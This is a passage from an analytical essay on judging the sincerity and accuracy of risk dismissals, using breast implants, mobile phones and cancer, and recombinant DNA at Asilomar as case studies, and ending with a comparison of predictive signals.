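Critics of the review had some good points. *Institute of Medicine Report on Breast Implants*, a summary of their case, counts only 17 studies of the health of women with implants, most of them funded by manufacturers. One study included only one woman with implants. In another, no woman had had implants for more than two years, although autoimmune diseases often take longer to develop and be diagnosed. Most researchers relied on medical records without examining anyone, and looked for a few named diseases instead of the pain, memory loss and fatigue that women most often reported.

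In 2018 a much larger study seemed to support the critics. *US FDA Breast Implant Postapproval Studies* (Coroneos and colleagues, 2018) used manufacturers' follow-up data on 99,993 patients. Those with silicone implants had Sjögren syndrome (an immune disorder) at about eight times the rate expected in the general population, scleroderma at about seven times and rheumatoid arthritis at about six times. *Silicone Breast Implants Linked to Number of Complications* reports that the FDA publicly disagreed with the findings. Women who choose implants may differ from the general population in other ways, and the patients' rate of fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, was lower, according to Medical Xpress (2018).

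Researchers at the Mayo Clinic reexamined the question, conceding that the early studies might have been too small to detect an increase in rare diseases. In *Autoimmune Disease Outcomes of Women with Breast Implants*, Peterson, O'Byrne and colleagues (2020) matched 835 women who had implants with 2,505 who did not and checked their records for 26 autoimmune conditions. After ten years, 11.0% of the women with implants and 11.3% of those without had developed at least one. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of new disease, was 0.98, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.27.

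In the latest large study, *Risk of autoimmune and rheumatic diseases in breast cancer patients*, published in April 2026, Spoor, Mureau and colleagues followed 12,262 Dutch women treated for breast cancer, 3,082 of whom had implants. The median follow-up was 12 years. They found a hazard ratio of 1.06 for autoimmune or rheumatic disease, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.27. About 1 in 14 of the women developed such a disease, so even the top of that interval would mean only about two extra cases per 100 women. They also found no significant link with inflammatory arthritis, which would be surprising if implants multiplied the risk of rheumatoid arthritis by six. They could more easily have missed an increase in a disease as rare as scleroderma.

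These results largely answer the complaint that the studies were too small and short, at least for diagnosed diseases taken together. They don't settle the argument over "breast implant illness", a name for symptoms such as fatigue, joint pain and night sweats, for which there is no agreed diagnostic test. *Breast implant iatrogenics*, written by doctors at an Amsterdam clinic that has seen more than 2,000 women, argues that many physicians wrongly deny the condition, and notes that the FDA's boxed warning on implants mentions such symptoms. The 2025 review *Breast Implant Illness* discusses reports that patients felt better after having their implants removed. By contrast, the Netherlands Cancer Institute's *No increased risk of autoimmune or rheumatic diseases* cites the institute's earlier finding that women with reconstructions after a mastectomy were no more likely to have these symptoms.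 That is reassuring for cancer patients, but women with cosmetic implants may differ from them.

### A lymphoma found later

In 2006 the FDA again allowed general sales of silicone implants, from two other manufacturers. In 2011 it identified a possible link between breast implants and anaplastic large-cell lymphoma, which can develop around an implant. The FDA's *Medical Device Reports of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma* lists 1,380 cases and 64 deaths worldwide reported to the agency by June 2024. At least 73% of the cases involved textured implants, and 86% involved implants made by Allergan. The FDA does not name Dow Corning among the manufacturers, though 6% of the reports did not identify a manufacturer.

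The relative risk of this lymphoma is high, but the absolute risk is small. Awesome Capital (2025), a blog, reposted a report on a study in which seven of about 61,000 women with implants after a mastectomy developed the lymphoma in the breast. The researchers would have expected a sixth of one case, so this was about 42 times the expected number. Estimates of the lifetime risk with textured implants range from 1 in 3,817 to 1 in 30,000, according to an FDA notice in Surgical Times (2018).

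Dow Corning's denial that implants cause autoimmune disease has therefore held up well, but its assurance that an implant should last a lifetime has not. Rylee's 1992 statement that "science supports the safety" of implants went far beyond the evidence he had. In Bernard Williams's terms, the company may have been sincere about autoimmune disease but lacked accuracy, because it had taken so little care to find out.

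Someone who read only the company's papers in 1992 would have been right to distrust its testing and its promises about durability, but wrong to conclude that silicone had caused Hopkins's disease, or at least that the papers proved it. A memo in which a scientist admits to having no long-term data is evidence that nobody knew whether the implants were harmful, and it would have been just as true if they had been harmless. The papers also gave no reason to suspect that textured implants, mostly from another manufacturer, would turn out to cause a rare lymphoma.

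## Mobile phones and cancer: a managed reputation and a dismissal that has held so far

In the 1990s Motorola, then the world's largest maker of mobile communications equipment, planned how to play down a study suggesting that microwaves damage DNA. It worked with Burson-Marsteller, the public relations firm that also advised Dow Corning on its implants. Even so, studies of phone users have so far supported the industry's denial that phones cause cancer.

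A phone sends out radio waves, and the user's head absorbs some of their energy. Unlike X-rays, radio waves carry too little energy per photon to knock electrons out of atoms, and nobody has established another way they could cause cancer at permitted levels. Public alarm began in January 1993, when a Florida man's claim that a mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumour became national news.

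### Broken DNA in rats

Henry Lai and Narendra Singh, of the University of Washington in Seattle, exposed rats to microwaves for two hours at power levels that safety standards of the time allowed. Afterwards they found more single-strand breaks in the DNA of the rats' brain cells. They also reported breaks through both strands, which are harder for a cell to repair.

The finding was worrying because damaged DNA can lead to cancer, but a two-hour experiment could not show whether the rats would have developed tumours. Lai and Singh had also used a frequency of 2.45 GHz, about three times that of mobile phones at the time.

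### "War-gaming" the result

On 13 December 1994, before Lai and Singh had published, Norman Sandler of Motorola's communications department wrote to Michael Kehs at Burson-Marsteller about how to respond to their research. Microwave News' *Motorola, Microwaves and DNA Breaks* (1997) reproduces the memo, with extracts from a draft position paper. Robert Weisshappel, who ran Motorola's mobile-phone business, had insisted on a sentence or two that "puts a damper on speculation arising from this research". He also wanted the company to stress that the experiment had not used phone frequencies. Sandler thought this argument was logical but wanted to give it less emphasis. He added that they had "sufficiently war-gamed the Lai-Singh issue" and could soon return to more pressing matters.

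The draft position paper advised against putting anyone from Motorola on camera. It recommended that the Scientific Advisory Group, which the industry had set up to study phones and cancer, speak to the media first, followed by the industry's trade association. Motorola was also recruiting outside experts "willing and able to reassure the public", and wanted some respected geneticists with no background in radio-frequency research. A listener who knew how Motorola had chosen these experts should have given their statements little weight.

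The memo became public in early 1997. *Motorola Memo Raises Questions About WTR Research* (Gregson, 1997) reports that when a reporter asked whether phones posed a health risk, Jim Caile, a marketing vice-president at Motorola, said he had "a zero concern about that". A spokesman for the industry's own research body was more cautious, and said the body had repeatedly told the public that existing studies did not rule out brain cancer.

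*Motorola counters research memo* (Gregson, 1997) reproduces a letter to the editor in which Albert Brashear, Motorola's communications chief, replied. He wrote that the company had contacted Lai and Singh months before any newsletter planned a story, and had commissioned independent scientists to repeat their experiment. He also cited a study of more than 93,000 Motorola employees, which found significantly fewer brain cancer deaths than expected from national averages. That comparison favors the company, because people well enough to hold a job tend to be healthier than the general population. Brashear said Motorola wanted people to judge the research by "sound science", particularly when a study might prompt unfounded speculation "bearing on issues in litigation".

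These papers are good evidence of motive. Motorola's managers were worried about publicity and lawsuits, and were preparing reassuring statements before other scientists could check the result. They would probably have wanted much the same statements if they had privately feared that Lai and Singh were right, which makes the dismissal reputation-driven.

The papers are much weaker evidence of what the managers believed. Nobody in them admits to thinking that phones cause cancer, whereas Alan Rodgman did admit to thinking that cigarettes do. But the position paper was a script for answering reporters, so we wouldn't expect a confession in it. Paying independent scientists to repeat the experiment is slightly better evidence of sincerity, because a company that expected them to confirm the damage would have risked more by funding them.

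The papers also contain no new data on whether phones are dangerous. The most useful passage is an argument in the draft answers that if phone signals damaged DNA, "we would expect to see increased cancer rates" among exposed people. In 1994 this was weak reassurance, because few people had used a mobile phone long enough for a slow-growing tumour to develop. Checking cancer rates was still the right test, and researchers later did so.

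### Who paid for the experiments

Tobacco funding had been associated with reassuring reviews of passive smoking. Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006), in *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects*, looked for a similar funding effect in phone research. They collected 59 experiments that exposed volunteers to phone-type radiation and measured outcomes such as brain waves, hormones, memory and headaches. They checked whether each team had reported at least one statistically significant effect.

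| Source of funding | Studies | At least one significant effect | Authors concluded there was no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 12 | 4 (33%) | 10 (83%) |
| Public or charity | 11 | 9 (82%) | 5 (45%) |
| Mixed, including industry | 14 | 10 (71%) | 4 (29%) |
| Not reported | 22 | 17 (77%) | 5 (23%) |

Studies funded only by industry had about a ninth the odds of reporting an effect that studies with public or charity funding had (odds ratio 0.11, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.78). The interval is wide because the comparison includes only 23 studies. Adjusting separately for study quality, the number of outcomes and other features made little difference.

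It is harder to say which group was closer to the truth. The publicly funded studies tested a median of ten outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold, testing ten unrelated outcomes gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so some of their positive results were probably flukes. The industry-funded teams tested a median of 17.5 outcomes and should have had even more false alarms, but they reported far fewer positive results. They may have left some out, though related outcomes tend to rise and fall together, which makes false alarms less common than this calculation suggests. Huss and colleagues add that public agencies and charities might favour researchers with an environmentalist agenda. The studies with mixed funding were the best designed, and most of them reported effects.

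None of these experiments measured cancer. Huss and colleagues considered including studies of disease in the population but found that practically all were publicly funded, so industry funding is a poor explanation for reassuring results on cancer.

Phone makers and network operators helped fund Interphone, a 13-country study of brain tumours, through the International Union against Cancer. The funding statement in *Diagnostic radiological examinations and risk of intracranial tumours in adults*, a later paper from the project, describes agreements that guaranteed the researchers' scientific independence. Despite the industry funding, Interphone produced some of the most worrying results about phones, including a higher risk among long-term users in its main paper, published in 2010.

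### What happened to phone users

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a specialist cancer body, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which decided in 2011 to class radio-frequency radiation as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". IARC relied mainly on two large case-control studies, in which researchers asked people with and without tumours about their past phone use. Such studies are vulnerable to recall bias, because a patient looking for an explanation may remember making more calls than they did.

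The WHO later commissioned reviews of several possible health effects. The review of cancer in people, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024), combined evidence from 63 articles with participants from 22 countries. The relative risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour, was 1.01 for phone users compared with people who did not use phones regularly, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.13. The risk did not rise with years of use, hours on the phone or number of calls. The reviewers had "moderate certainty" that phones do not increase the risk of brain tumours. For children and young adults the relative risk was 1.06, but the interval reached 1.51, so this estimate is less precise.

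The reviewers also considered the test that Motorola's writers had suggested. Several research teams had calculated how many extra brain tumours would appear in national cancer statistics if phones were as dangerous as some case-control studies implied, then compared this with the number doctors had diagnosed. Three of these simulations ruled out an increase in risk of more than 50% after ten or more years of use. This is strong evidence against a large effect because it doesn't depend on patients' memories. It can't exclude a small increase, or tumours that take several decades to appear.

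In the second part of the review, Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues (2025) found no association between mobile phones and leukaemia, non-Hodgkin's lymphoma or thyroid cancer. They had only three to five studies of each disease and rated the certainty as low.

### Tumours in male rats

The companion review of animal experiments was less reassuring. In *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, Mevissen and colleagues (2025) examined 52 studies and found little or no evidence of cancer in most organs. But they reported high certainty that the radiation increased gliomas in male rats, as well as malignant schwannomas of the heart, which grow from the cells that insulate nerves. They rated the evidence as moderate for lymphoma and for certain tumours of the adrenal gland, liver and lung. The two high-certainty types resemble the tumours that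 had concerned IARC in people, glioma and acoustic neuroma. Mevissen and colleagues cautioned that applying the results to humans is particularly complex because nobody knows how the radiation would cause cancer.

Their high ratings depend heavily on an experiment by the US National Toxicology Program (NTP), which reported "clear evidence" of heart tumours in male rats in 2018. The experiment's highest dose, 6 watts per kilogram over the whole body, was 75 times the Australian limit for the public. The exposed male rats also lived longer than the unexposed ones, so they had more time to develop tumours. Between 50% and 62% of them survived to the end of the experiment, compared with 28% of the unexposed males.

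In 2026 scientists at Germany's radiation protection office pooled the animal studies they considered similar enough, which Mevissen and colleagues had declined to do. The German scientists lowered the certainty of the evidence from high to low, according to *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026) from ARPANSA, the Australian radiation safety agency. Their odds ratio for glioma was 3.3 (interval 0.46 to 23.84), which is compatible with no effect. For heart schwannoma it was 9.11 (interval 1.51 to 54.84), which is very imprecise but still points to an increase. Mevissen and colleagues conceded many smaller errors but maintained that data from rats of different strains should not be pooled.

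Teams in Japan and Korea have also repeated part of the NTP experiment, at 4 watts per kilogram for more than 18 hours a day over two years. ARPANSA's *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026) reports that neither team found a significant increase in tumours or any DNA damage. But each team exposed only 70 rats. If radiation tripled the rate of a rare tumour from 1% to 3%, a group that size would have about two cases instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Microwave News' *NTP Lite* (2026) quotes three critics who argue that the design "systematically biased the project toward null results". The new experiments make the NTP findings less convincing but do not refute them.

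### The reviewers' ties

Critics also object to the people who reviewed the human studies. Ken Karipidis works for ARPANSA and was vice-chair of the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), whose exposure limits many countries have adopted. Microwave News' *Old Wine in New Bottles* (2024) argues that all five main architects of the review had repeatedly rejected a cancer risk before they began. Evidence of harm would embarrass anyone who helped to set or defend the existing limits. James Lin, a former ICNIRP member and now a critic, writes in *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* that the WHO project behind the reviews has acknowledged that up to half the funds it raised came from industry. The review of human studies, however, names only the WHO and public bodies in New Zealand, Italy and Australia as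 its funders.

These ties are a reason to check the reviewers' choices, some of which mattered. A Korean and American team had earlier analysed nearly the same studies and found an increased risk of tumours. The International Commission on the Biological Effects of Electromagnetic Fields, which scientists formed as a counterweight to ICNIRP, accuses Karipidis and colleagues of relying on badly designed studies, distorting the evidence on cancer trends and understating the uncertainty about slow-growing tumours. Critics conclude in *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025) that the reviews "cannot be used as proof of safety".

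That conclusion is fair, since moderate certainty is not proof. But the critics have commitments of their own, and their objections do not explain why brain cancer rates have not risen as the more alarming studies implied they should. BERENIS, a Swiss expert group, takes a middle position in its *Assessment of WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of RF-EMF* (2025). It considers the evidence too ambivalent for firm conclusions, but sees "hardly any indication for substantial health impacts" in healthy people.

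### What the authorities now say

IARC has kept its 2011 classification, which indicates a possible hazard but does not estimate its size. Its advisers recommended a new evaluation as a high priority in 2019 and again in 2024. By late 2025 the agency had not announced a date, according to *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection*. The WHO is preparing a separate assessment based on the commissioned reviews.

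American health authorities have become less reassuring. In January 2026 the FDA took down web pages about mobile phones, including one stating that the weight of evidence "has not linked" their radiation to any health problems (Stieber, 2026). A spokesperson for its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), called these "old conclusions" and said the department would study the subject. The administration gave no new evidence for the change, according to Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., shifts focus to questioning whether cell phones are safe*. On 17 September 2026 HHS (2026) asked experts and the public for evidence on the possible health effects of electromagnetic fields.

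## Recombinant DNA: scientists who raised the alarm and then withdrew it

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments, including ones they wanted to do themselves. They feared that the work might turn harmless bacteria into dangerous ones. Within five years several of them were arguing that they had exaggerated the danger, and their revised view has held up so far. It is harder to argue that these scientists would have called the work safe whatever they believed, because they were withdrawing their own warning rather than denying other people's accusations, as the makers of cigarettes, implants and phones were.

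### Tumour genes in gut bacteria

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA at chosen places with proteins called restriction enzymes. Some of these enzymes leave a short single strand, or "sticky end", at each cut. Two pieces with matching ends will join, even if one came from a toad and the other from a bacterium. A researcher can splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to each other. Once the plasmid is put into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the new gene each time it divides. Most laboratories used the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), which also lives in the human gut.

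In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the hybrid into E. coli. That June, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and Pollack did not want anyone putting its genes into a bacterium that grows in the human gut. Time's *Doomsday* later called the feared result a "slow-ticking cancer time bomb". Berg consulted other scientists, and that autumn he postponed putting the hybrid into E. coli.

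SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, but experts who met in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, knew of no change in cancer rates among the several million people who had received the vaccine. That year, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics and put the hybrid into E. coli. This raised a second fear, that harmless gut bacteria might acquire genes for toxins or drug resistance and pass them to germs that cause disease.

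### The pause and the rules

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The signers, who included Boyer and Cohen, conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the pause to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

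Everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who had not signed the letter, pledged to stop experiments he already had under way. The biologists stopped before looking for evidence of harm, whereas DuPont's promise about CFCs a year later was to stop if reputable evidence of harm appeared.

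About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Many knew a lot about DNA but little about disease. When one working group proposed strict rules, Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked which of its members had handled germs that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of E. coli, rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria. But expertise did not always reassure people. Stanley Falkow, who knew an enormous amount about bacteria, was among the more cautious participants.

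To resolve the argument, Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning the participants voted to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five opposed the final statement, including Cohen and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, although both had signed the 1974 letter.

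Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed four levels of containment to match the estimated risk. The lowest would require researchers to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, and the highest would require them to work behind airlocks and shower on the way out. They still wanted some experiments postponed, including any with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

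They also wrote that many of the hazards might turn out to be "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect", and that the rules should be strictest at the beginning. They wrote this before they had any test results to explain away, which makes their later retraction more believable. It would be more believable still if they had also said in advance which results would count as evidence.

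The NIH issued detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976 and could withhold grants from anyone who broke them. For riskier work, it required strains of E. coli K-12 so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. In 1977, a meeting of specialists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the idea that K-12 could easily become a dangerous gut germ. Signers of the 1974 letter soon cited this kind of expert agreement to argue against new laws. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, no experiment with E. coli had caused harm by the time looser guidelines took effect in January 1979. The NIH dropped most of the remaining restrictions in the early 1980s.

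### Giving mice a tumour virus

The 1976 rules rested largely on guesswork, so NIH scientists including Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin set up a direct test. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours in rodents. They put its DNA into weakened E. coli and exposed mice to the bacteria. If the mice caught polyoma, that would be evidence that bacteria could spread a tumour virus, which they do not normally do.

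The team also had to find out how infectious the viral DNA was without any bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reported that an injection of between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram was enough, on average, to infect a mouse. Whole virus particles were 10,000 to 100,000 times as efficient. Mice that ate microgram quantities of the DNA, at least 1,000 times the injected dose, did not become infected. Loose viral DNA in the gut therefore posed little danger to them, but this result alone could not show what living bacteria might do with it.

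The team published its tests of the recombinant material in *Science* in 1979. The NIH presented the findings as reassuring, though the team reported that some of the material was infectious.

Critics say the NIH made the test too easy to pass. Grist, an environmental magazine, describes a transcript of a 1976 planning meeting that the historian Susan Wright found in an archive. One virologist said that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but would take them "politically in the wrong direction". Another called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The group settled on weakened bacteria. Grist adds that the bacteria gave some animals tumours and that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. The claim about publication is misleading, given what the team published in *Science*, but the remarks in the transcript are damaging.

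Using weakened bacteria can make a negative result much less informative. Suppose that if gut bacteria can spread tumour viruses, a test will detect this 80% of the time with a hardy strain but only 30% of the time with a weakened one. (Both figures are invented, and the example assumes no false alarms.) Someone who was initially 50% sure that the bacteria were safe should be 83% sure after a negative result with the hardy strain, but only 59% sure after one with the weakened strain.

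The virologists had a scientific reason to test weakened bacteria, because the rules required them for work with animal viruses. The experiment could therefore help to show whether work done under the rules was safe, but it was a poor guide to what would happen if laboratories went back to hardier strains. It also covered only one virus, in mice, and provided no information about toxin genes. No practical number of mice could have revealed an accident that happens once in a million exposures.

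Experience has since provided better evidence. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of recombinant DNA research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic germ. The historian Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that engineered microbes now make insulin. People have therefore long grown them well beyond a few guarded laboratories. Fredrickson argues that anyone judging the Asilomar meeting should ignore this safety record, because the participants could not have known it. That is fair when judging whether their caution was reasonable, but the record is the main reason to think their later dismissal was accurate.

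### Did they mean the warning, or the retraction?

Watson later denied that the alarm had been sincere. In the annual report of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1977), which he directed, he wrote that none of the signers had been deeply worried and that he could not recall "even five seconds of mild anxiety" before signing. He described the letter as a response to other people's fears of genetic engineering. If he was right, scientists can warn of a risk for the sake of their reputation, just as companies can deny one.

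But by then Watson was campaigning against the rules, and he could not know what ten other people had felt. At the January 1973 meeting, a colleague had suggested that progress against cancer might justify five or ten deaths. Watson objected that the people who died might have had no part in the research. He was talking about tumour viruses in general, but he evidently took laboratory accidents seriously.

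Berg's conduct is better evidence. He postponed his own experiment in 1971, when the public had never heard of the issue and he had little to gain from looking responsible. Curtiss also gave up work in progress. The general pause of 1974 was a weaker signal, because it lasted only about seven months, covered only some experiments and applied to everyone at once. A scientist who stops alone may lose a discovery to a rival, but one who stops along with all the rivals mostly loses time. (AI companies have proposed pauses and limits too, but proposing one costs far less than observing it.)

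The restrictions that followed slowed research more. LeRoy Walters, a former member of the NIH's advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee set research back by two or three years at most, which is a long time in a competitive field. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) quotes Rowe, also a member of the committee, on what the technique meant to young geneticists: "You're dead if you don't do it."

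The scientists also had plenty of reasons to want the research judged safe. According to The Harvard Crimson, at the start of 1977 Harvard researchers held about $530,000 in NIH grants for recombinant DNA work, and Stanford's biochemists held about $1.4 million. Stanford and the University of California were seeking a patent on Boyer and Cohen's technique. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, though none became law. By 1980 companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were preparing for large-scale production, and some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to abolish the NIH committee or make its rules voluntary.

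The retraction was convenient, and it came while the scientists were lobbying against legislation. But most of these interests already existed in a weaker form in 1974, when Berg and the others raised the alarm anyway. They also asked for risk experiments in their original letter, and the NIH team published its results, including some unwelcome ones. An open test is a good signal of sincerity if the people who run it are prepared to publish a bad result and have not chosen a design that makes one unlikely. The polyoma test met the first condition better than the second. Most of the signers were probably worried in 1974 about something they did not understand well, and honestly changed their minds as they learned more. Their interests may have helped them accept reassuring evidence quickly.

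### Who was in the room

Critics object that Asilomar left control with the people who wanted to do the research. Berg chose the final participants, nearly all of them leading molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. Science for the People, a watchdog group whose members included molecular biologists, argued in an open letter that the profession could not regulate this work wisely alone and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers warned the scientists about legal liability and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up controlling their work. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the job themselves.

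The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw another conflict of interest, because the NIH would both fund the research and police it. His objection also applies to the polyoma experiments that tested the risk, since NIH scientists designed and ran them.

The organisers also kept the agenda narrow. *Spineless again*, a report by the campaign group Biosafety Now, cites Cobb as saying that they deliberately left out biological weapons. GMWatch (2025), another campaign group, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that they excluded ethical issues such as human genetic intervention and focused "on the means, not the ends". The narrow agenda made agreement possible in four days, but it also limits what the scientists' later reassurance covers. The safety record supports their reassurance about accidental epidemics from ordinary laboratory work, but it is not evidence that a government or a terrorist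 could not use the same techniques to make a weapon.

### The anniversary and mirror life

Scientists, historians and others gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that Luis Campos, the historian who led the organising, described three rival views of the original meeting. Some people remember it as a model of responsible self-government, others as a needless disruption of good research, and others as a self-serving attempt by an elite to escape regulation. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers on the 1975 panel, told Michigan Public (2025) that the participants had been "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work".

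Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-regulation may have protected scientists' freedom in the short run but eventually bred distrust. The organisers of the Asilomar anniversary meeting faced some of that distrust when 49 organisations signed a statement challenging the meeting's democratic legitimacy (GMWatch, *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*, 2025).

In late 2024 a group of scientists, including some who had worked towards making mirror bacteria, warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such cells and that natural predators might be unable to control them. Many of the molecules in living things, including the building blocks of proteins, could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Biosafety Now, which is usually critical of the profession,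 reports broad agreement at the 2025 meeting on drawing red lines around mirror life and biological weapons.

The warning shows that biologists can still speak against work that some of them had hoped to do. Most of them probably gave up less than Berg's generation did in the 1974 pause, because nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium, while Berg's generation already had a working technique and experiments waiting.

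## Which signals predicted sincerity and which predicted accuracy

No single signal separates the four dismissals that failed from the three that have held up so far. A company's own research contradicting its public claims comes closest. That happened with cigarettes and oil, but it also happened to some extent with breast implants, where the company was right about the main charge. The best evidence of sincerity is what people did with their own money and careers, but only two of the seven cases have good evidence of that kind.

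In the table, "unknown" means there seems to be no good evidence either way. The last two columns are judgements, and the sincerity column is the less reliable of the two.

| Case | Own research contradicted public claims | Personal stakes matched the claim | Stated a condition for withdrawal | Outsiders could test the argument | Hedged wording | Earlier risk claims had proved right | Sincere? | Held up? |
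|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Yes | Weak evidence | Yes, vague | Partly | Yes | No, by 1994 | No | No |
| Oil and climate | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No, by 2015 | Mostly not | No |
| CFCs | Briefly, in 1986 | Unknown | Yes, vague | Yes | Yes | No, by 1986 | Mixed | No |
| Mortgage securities | Not on house prices | Yes | Unknown | Only by waiting | Hardly | Unknown | Mostly, on house prices | No |
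| Breast implants | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Sometimes | No, on durability | Possibly, on autoimmune disease | Yes, on autoimmune disease |
| Mobile phones | No sign of it | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Sometimes | Unknown | Unknown | So far |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes for the alarm, not for the retraction | No | Yes | Yes | No, on the alarm | Probably | So far |

### Plans for publicity and records of harm

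In 1969 someone at Brown & Williamson wrote that doubt was the company's product. In 1994 a Motorola manager wrote that the company had "war-gamed" a study of damaged DNA. Both documents show people managing public fears when they should have been finding out whether they were justified. Cigarettes cause cancer, but the best evidence so far is that phones do not, so a listener who treated such papers as evidence of harm would have been right about cigarettes and wrong about phones.

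We should expect this if companies prepare their publicity the same way whether or not the product is dangerous. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter for the European Environment Agency, describes firms that recruit scientists and media experts in advance. If someone links a product to a hazard, these experts deny the risk or cast doubt on it, "regardless of whether the risk is real or not". A publicity plan is therefore good evidence that a dismissal is reputation-driven, but its likelihood ratio for error is probably not much above 1.

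A document that records evidence of harm is different, because its contents depend partly on what the product actually does. Alan Rodgman's department at R.J. Reynolds found carcinogens in cigarette smoke, Exxon's scientists forecast the warming that later occurred, and DuPont's scientists correctly concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would thin the ozone layer. Only DuPont soon changed its public position to match its scientists' findings, which is a large part of the reason for rating its sincerity as mixed.

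Dow Corning's hidden dog results are the exception, since some inflammation was likely whether or not silicone causes lupus. A damaging result doesn't prove harm if a harmless product would often produce the same result.

A company's lack of damaging results is reassuring only if it ran tests that would probably have found the harm. Dow Corning had no long-term data to contradict its claims because it had not collected any. Bankers who dealt in mortgage securities seem to have had no secret forecast of a housing crash, and they were still wrong.

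### Personal stakes

The managers who bought second homes in 2005 were almost certainly sincere about house prices, but they were wrong. Paul Berg gave up an experiment in 1971 because of a danger that now looks much smaller than it did then. Berg warned of a risk and the managers ignored one, but in both cases their personal sacrifice or exposure was good evidence that they were sincere and poor evidence that they were right.

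People act on false beliefs the same way they act on true ones, so once a listener knows what a banker believes and what evidence the banker had, the listener learns nothing more about the risk from the banker's purchase of a house. An outsider could learn something about the risk from the purchase only if the banker had better information, and the managers who issued mortgage securities, who should have had the best information, lost the most by trading homes.

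Private information could matter more in other cases. If a chemist has seen unpublished test results and still gives the product to their own children, the results were probably reassuring. Even then, an outsider would learn more by reading the results.

Personal stakes can also be poor evidence of sincerity, as they were for the tobacco executives who smoked. Behaviour is good evidence only if a person who privately feared the harm would avoid that behaviour and could easily do so. Buying a second home meets that test much better than smoking does.

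### Conditions, outside tests and past records

DuPont and Philip Morris both said what would make them stop, and both were wrong to dismiss the risk. The three dismissals that have held up seem to have had no stated condition for withdrawal. These seven cases therefore give no reason to think that dismissals with such conditions are more likely to be right.

Testability is a more useful signal, though mostly because outsiders who can test an argument don't have to rely on the speaker. Anyone with access to cancer statistics could check Motorola's argument that dangerous phones would raise cancer rates, whatever they thought of the company's motives.

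Oil companies' arguments could also be tested, and they failed those tests. A testable argument is therefore not especially likely to be true. The test result is what matters, and for slow harms it may come decades after the public has to decide.

The tobacco companies' claims about proof were harder to test because the companies could reject any study as insufficient. That is a reason for suspicion, although someone with a weak but honest case might also be vague about what would count as proof.

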